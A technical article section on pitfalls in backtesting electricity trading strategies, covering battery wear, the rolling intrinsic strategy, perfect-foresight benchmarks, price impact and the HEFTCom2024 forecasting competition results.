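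Battery wear could cost far more. The battery in that simulation earned 55 euros per cycle. Serafin and Nitka deduct 50 euros per cycle for wear in their simulation and say that a realistic cost is closer to 100. At 50 euros, wear would take nearly all of the 146,237 euros, and at 100 the average cycle would lose money, although a strategy that accounted for wear would skip the least profitable cycles. Hirsch and colleagues assume only 4 euros per megawatt-hour, or at most about 8 euros for a full cycle of a one-megawatt-hour battery.

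Physical and contractual limits also affect profit. A battery that loses 5% of the energy when charging and 5% when discharging returns about 90% of what it buys, so after charging at 60 euros per megawatt-hour, it has to sell at about 66.50 to break even. Warranties usually limit the number of cycles per year. Oeltz and Pfingsten (2025), in *Rolling intrinsic for battery valuation in day-ahead and intraday markets*, found that allowing two cycles a day instead of one raised the average daily profit of a two-megawatt-hour battery from 341 to 466 euros. Two backtests of the same battery are therefore comparable only if they use the same cycle limit and wear cost.

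Orders also take time to reach the exchange. In Hirsch and colleagues' simulation, an order that accepts an existing offer arrives after a short delay, and the exchange cancels it if the offer is gone by then. In an auction, a battery operator may succeed in buying energy but fail to sell it, and so be left with energy it did not plan to keep. Oeltz and Pfingsten describe a type of order that avoids this because the exchange must accept both the purchase and the sale or neither.

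A futures trader also needs cash, because the exchange requires a deposit as collateral and settles gains and losses every day. A future for 10 megawatts through a calendar year covers 87,600 megawatt-hours, so if the price moves 20 euros per megawatt-hour against the trader, the trader owes about 1.75 million euros almost at once. A trader who could not raise the money would have had to close the position at a loss, even if the price later recovered and the backtest shows a profit. The analyst can check for this by comparing the deposit plus the largest accumulated loss with the cash the trader would have had.

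### The rolling intrinsic strategy

Battery studies often use the rolling intrinsic strategy as a reference. Its intrinsic value is the profit a trader can lock in immediately at current prices. The strategy repeats three steps:

1. Read the current bid and ask for every delivery period still open.
2. Find the charging schedule that earns the most at those prices, given the battery's limits and the trades already made.
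3. Trade the difference between the new schedule and the old one, then start again when prices change.

Suppose an empty battery can store 1 megawatt-hour and has no losses or fees. The table shows bids and asks in euros at two moments on the previous afternoon.

| Delivery hour | First bid / ask | Later bid / ask |
|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | 25 / 27 | 29 / 32 |
| 18:00 | 58 / 60 | 66 / 68 |
| 19:00 | 63 / 65 | 62 / 64 |

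At first, the strategy buys the 03:00 hour at 27 and sells the 19:00 hour at 63, for a profit of 36 euros. Later it buys back the 19:00 hour at 64 and sells the 18:00 hour at 66, which adds 2 euros. A trader who correctly expected the 18:00 price to rise would have bought at 27, waited, and sold at 66 for a profit of 39. But if both evening bids had fallen to 50, waiting would have earned only 23.

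The rolling intrinsic strategy needs no price forecast and makes only trades that are profitable at current prices, so it is hard to overfit. According to Schaurecker and colleagues, it is nearly optimal for gas storage. For batteries it leaves more room for improvement, because it sells the battery's flexibility at the first profitable price.

Hirsch and colleagues added forecasts to this strategy, which raised profits for two-hour and four-hour batteries but lowered them for batteries that discharge fully in one hour. For the largest one-hour battery, every fixed combination of settings they tried did worse than the strategy without forecasts. They attribute the difference to diversification, because a longer-lasting battery spreads its trades over more hours and so loses less from one bad forecast.

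For each delivery day, the backtest used the settings that had earned the most over a recent 30-day period. That period excluded the day before delivery, because trading for Wednesday opens on Tuesday afternoon, before Tuesday's full results are known. Choosing settings daily earned slightly less than using the best fixed settings, which a trader could have identified only afterwards.

Results for the rolling intrinsic strategy depend heavily on the assumed trading speed. In Schaurecker and colleagues' backtest on German orders from 2021, responding to every relevant change earned 14% more than re-optimising every minute and 58% more than re-optimising hourly. Oeltz and Pfingsten tested slower trading on prices from June 2024 to July 2025, and the table shows the average daily profits for their two-hour battery.

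| Assumption | Profit, euros a day |
|---|---|
| Trade every 5 minutes, with a bid–ask spread | 297 |
| Trade every 30 minutes, with a bid–ask spread | 256 |
| Trade every 5 minutes, no bid–ask spread | 323 |
| Trade at an index of the last 500 megawatts traded | 453 |

The index in the last row shows how misleading an average price can be. Nobody can trade at it, because it can't be calculated until trading on the exchange has finished. Yet Oeltz and Pfingsten note that many authors estimate battery revenue from such indices.

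Their own method may also be somewhat optimistic. They had records of completed trades, not of the orders on offer, so they estimated the bid and ask from the lower and upper parts of the price range in the previous five minutes. They used those same prices both to choose trades and to fill them, although some of the prices may no longer have been available. The pessimistic bid and ask estimates offset this to an unknown extent. Hornek and colleagues handle timing more carefully. They base the battery's trading decisions on the last four trades but fill its orders at the average price of the following minute.

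### Perfect foresight and realistic forecasts

Many battery studies report what an operator would have earned by knowing all prices in advance. This is a useful upper limit, but a forecast-based strategy earns less. Hornek and colleagues calculated both figures for batteries with a capacity of 1 megawatt-hour, so a battery with a longer duration has less power.

| Time to discharge fully | Profit with forecasts, euros | Profit with perfect foresight, euros | Share achieved |
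|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 146,237 | 164,400 | 89% |
| 2 hours | 91,644 | 100,000 | 92% |
| 4 hours | 54,466 | 58,606 | 93% |

The forecast was just the average of the last four trades, or an earlier auction price for periods more than five hours away. Perfect foresight in this set-up appears to mean knowing the price of the next trades. An operator who also knew how prices would move over the following hours could earn more, so the forecast would achieve a lower share of the perfect-foresight earnings. The small gaps therefore do not mean that forecasting intraday prices is nearly solved.

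Perfect foresight of each market separately does not always give the highest total revenue. *Optimized Operation of Standalone Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025) simulated a battery that trades in the day-ahead auction, then an intraday auction, then the continuous market. With perfect forecasts for all three, it earned 131,500 euros in May 2024. Replacing the perfect day-ahead forecast with a commercial one raised the total to 132,100 euros, because the battery earned more in the later markets. The best schedule for the first auction can reduce what the battery earns in the next. Using a commercial forecast for the intraday auction as well lowered the total to 126,500 euros. All three cases assumed perfect forecasts for continuous trading, which provided more than half of the revenue in the first case.

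A high share of the perfect-foresight profit is also less impressive than it sounds. Le Roux-Tardif (2026), in *Price Information Is Not Enough*, tested a two-hour battery on 939 days of French day-ahead prices. With perfect foresight it earned 61,100 euros per megawatt a year. A schedule based only on the average price for each month and hour earned 47,500, or 78%. Any forecast of the next day's prices could therefore add at most 13,600 euros. (The averages for each day came from all the other days in the data, including later ones, so a walk-forward version would probably earn a little less.)

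Using a poor forecast can be worse than using none. Le Roux-Tardif created artificial forecasts by adding random errors to the true prices. With a typical error of 40 euros per megawatt-hour, a battery scheduled as if the forecast were correct earned about 31,000 euros, far less than it would have earned if scheduled using monthly average prices. The errors were independent between periods, so they scrambled the order of cheap and expensive periods. Real forecast errors tend to affect neighbouring hours together and may reduce earnings less. A battery backtest should still include the average-price schedule, since a strategy that fails to beat it has gained nothing from its forecasts.

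If a backtest assumes perfect foresight for only one component, as Heiser and colleagues' wind-farm study does for the electrolyser, the analyst should report how much the profit falls when a forecast available at the time is used instead.

### The effect of one's own trades

A large purchase would have raised the price, but historical prices don't include that increase. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that their backtest leaves out such reactions. The omission matters most for larger batteries, which also had higher percentage gains from forecasts.

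A profit backtested on a small plant may also not scale up to a large one. In *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026), a one-megawatt battery in India earned 74,000 rupees a year more with the best forecasting method than with a regression, a difference of about 1% of the perfect-foresight profit. Multiplying by 100 gives 7.4 million rupees a year for a 100-megawatt plant, but the study gives this only as a rough figure because a plant that large would affect prices.

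The 2024 Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition included a price effect in its rules. Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, give the revenue for each half-hour as

$$R = xD + (y-x)\,\bigl(S - 0.07\,(y-x)\bigr)$$

A team sells electricity in the British day-ahead auction. Any difference between that amount and what its wind and solar farms then produce settles at the imbalance price, less 0.07 pounds for each megawatt-hour of surplus. The organisers used recent market data to estimate this adjustment, which accounts for the team's own effect on the price.

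Suppose output is 500 megawatt-hours, the day-ahead price is 60 pounds and the imbalance price is 74.

| Sold day-ahead, megawatt-hours | Revenue ignoring price impact | Revenue with price impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £37,000 | £19,500 |
| 300 | £32,800 | £30,000 |
| 400 | £31,400 | £30,700 |
| 500 | £30,000 | £30,000 |

Without price impact, the best plan seems to be to sell nothing day-ahead and take the higher imbalance price for everything. But a surplus of 500 megawatt-hours would push that price down from 74 to 39 pounds. Compared with selling exactly the output, holding back *u* megawatt-hours changes revenue by

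$$u\,(S-D) - 0.07\,u^2$$

This is largest when

$$u = \frac{S-D}{0.14}$$

which is 100 megawatt-hours here. The price difference on that volume is worth 1,400 pounds, and the price impact takes back half of it.

If the imbalance price is 14 pounds below the day-ahead price instead, holding back 100 megawatt-hours loses 2,100 pounds. A trader who always bets that amount must pick the right direction 75% of the time to break even. With a success rate of 56%, the best bet is 12 megawatt-hours, and its expected gain is about 10 pounds.

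### Three months of live forecasts

The competition's teams managed the output of a 3.6-gigawatt portfolio of the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm and solar farms in the east of England. By 09:20 UTC each day, they had to submit forecasts and bids for every half-hour of the next day. The scored period ran from 20 February to 19 May 2024. More than 170 teams registered, 66 submitted at least once and 24 finished.

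Browell and colleagues evaluated the forecasts with the pinball score, which extends the absolute error to forecasts of a range of outcomes. Lower scores are better. The table shows six of the teams, with their ranks in brackets.

| Team | Forecast error, megawatt-hours | Revenue, £ million |
|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 (1st) | 88.88 (1st) |
| UI BUD | 23.18 (2nd) | 88.07 (4th) |
| Rnt | 24.64 (3rd) | 88.29 (2nd) |
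| GEB | 25.16 (4th) | 88.18 (3rd) |
| LSEG Power Team | 25.74 (6th) | 85.71 (13th) |
| Ihubex | 29.22 (12th) | 87.64 (7th) |

Better forecasts generally brought more revenue. Among teams with an error below 31 megawatt-hours, each megawatt-hour less error was associated with about £180,000 more revenue (95% confidence interval £110,000 to £250,000). This excludes LSEG Power Team as an outlier, so the link between accuracy and revenue was looser than the estimate suggests.

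Teams could also bid strategically, by selling more or less than they expected to produce. SVK, Ihubex and GEB each gained more than £500,000 this way compared with bidding their central forecast, and no other team gained more than about £150,000. SVK, the winner, moved its bid in the profitable direction 56% of the time. Browell and colleagues estimate that a gain of £500,000 was worth as much as reducing the forecast error by more than 10%.

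Bidding a perfect forecast of output would have earned £92.0 million, a reported £3.2 million more than SVK earned. Perfect decisions, which also require knowing both prices, would have earned £105.2 million. Most of the remaining potential therefore depended on predicting the difference between the two prices, which even the best teams could do only slightly better than chance.

Rnt came second while mostly bidding its central forecast. It used its own AI weather models, which few traders had. When many wind farms produce less than forecast, the market is short of power and the imbalance price rises, so a company that also forecast too much production pays more for its shortfall. Rnt's errors coincided less with everyone else's. This advantage would probably shrink if more traders adopted similar weather models, and a backtest on old prices would not show that decline.

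### What went wrong in live operation

An export cable fault limited the wind farm's output from 19 January, before the competition first opened on 1 February. The owner had reported the fault through the official channel for plant outages, which neither the organisers nor the teams were monitoring. The organisers restarted the competition on 20 February to give teams time to adjust. A company trading real power would have had to bear its losses from those first weeks.

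The training data contained no comparable period of restricted output. Teams that forecast wind and solar separately could cap the wind forecast at the available capacity, while teams that forecast only the total found it harder to adapt. The organisers' benchmark model did not account for the fault and performed very poorly. The wind farm also stopped for seven hours on 23 March because wholesale prices were negative, and no team had predicted this.

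Technical problems also delayed some of the weather data. SVK had a separate model for each weather source, so when one source was missing, it could fill the gap with forecasts from the others. Testing the same model later on a complete archive would not show whether it could handle missing data. An analyst can test this by deleting some weather runs from the test data and checking that the model still produces a usable bid.

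In *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*, Pu, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe how their team, GEB, handled late prices. The latest available prices were usually four to five days old. The team therefore averaged the difference between day-ahead and imbalance prices at each time of day over the previous two months, because a five-day delay hardly changes an average over that period, rather than trying to extrapolate recent movements.

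### Live results compared with a rerun

Trading companies rarely publish a strategy's realised returns next to its original backtest. GEB's results allow a limited comparison, because the team later reran its finished method on the competition period.

| | Forecast error, megawatt-hours | Revenue, £ million |
|---|---|---|
| Live competition | 25.16 | 88.18 |
| Rerun with the finished method | 24.29 | 88.00 |

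The rerun's forecast error was 3.5% lower. Pu and colleagues explain that they developed the method gradually during the competition, so the early live forecasts came from less complete versions. In the rerun, the team applied everything it had learned by the end to the whole period.

Revenue, however, was £180,000 lower in the rerun, although the usual relation between error and revenue would imply an increase of about £160,000. The team had started bidding strategically only partway through the competition, so the live and rerun bids differed. The revenue gap is 0.2% of the total, and a few half-hours with extreme imbalance prices could account for it. The comparison doesn't measure the cost of placing real orders, because both revenue figures come from the competition's formula.

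### What live testing leaves open

Like the live platforms for pretrained models, the competition ruled out look-ahead leakage, so the organisers could let teams use any data they liked.

The competition still covered only one spring, with no autumn and little winter weather. Three months is a short time to separate skill from luck in trading, and second and fourth place were only £220,000 apart, about 0.25% of revenue.

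The trades were also simulated, with no fees, no intraday trading and no effect of a team's bid on the day-ahead price. The rules applied the same price impact of 0.07 pounds in every half-hour, although Browell and colleagues note that the real effect varies and is uncertain when traders place their day-ahead bids. The formula calculated each team's impact separately, whereas in a real market several large companies following similar signals would move the price together.

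Nearly two-thirds of the teams dropped out, typically after poor early results. An average over the 24 finishers would therefore overstate how well a typical entrant performed. A company introduces the same bias when it stops its losing strategies and reports the live record of only those still running.
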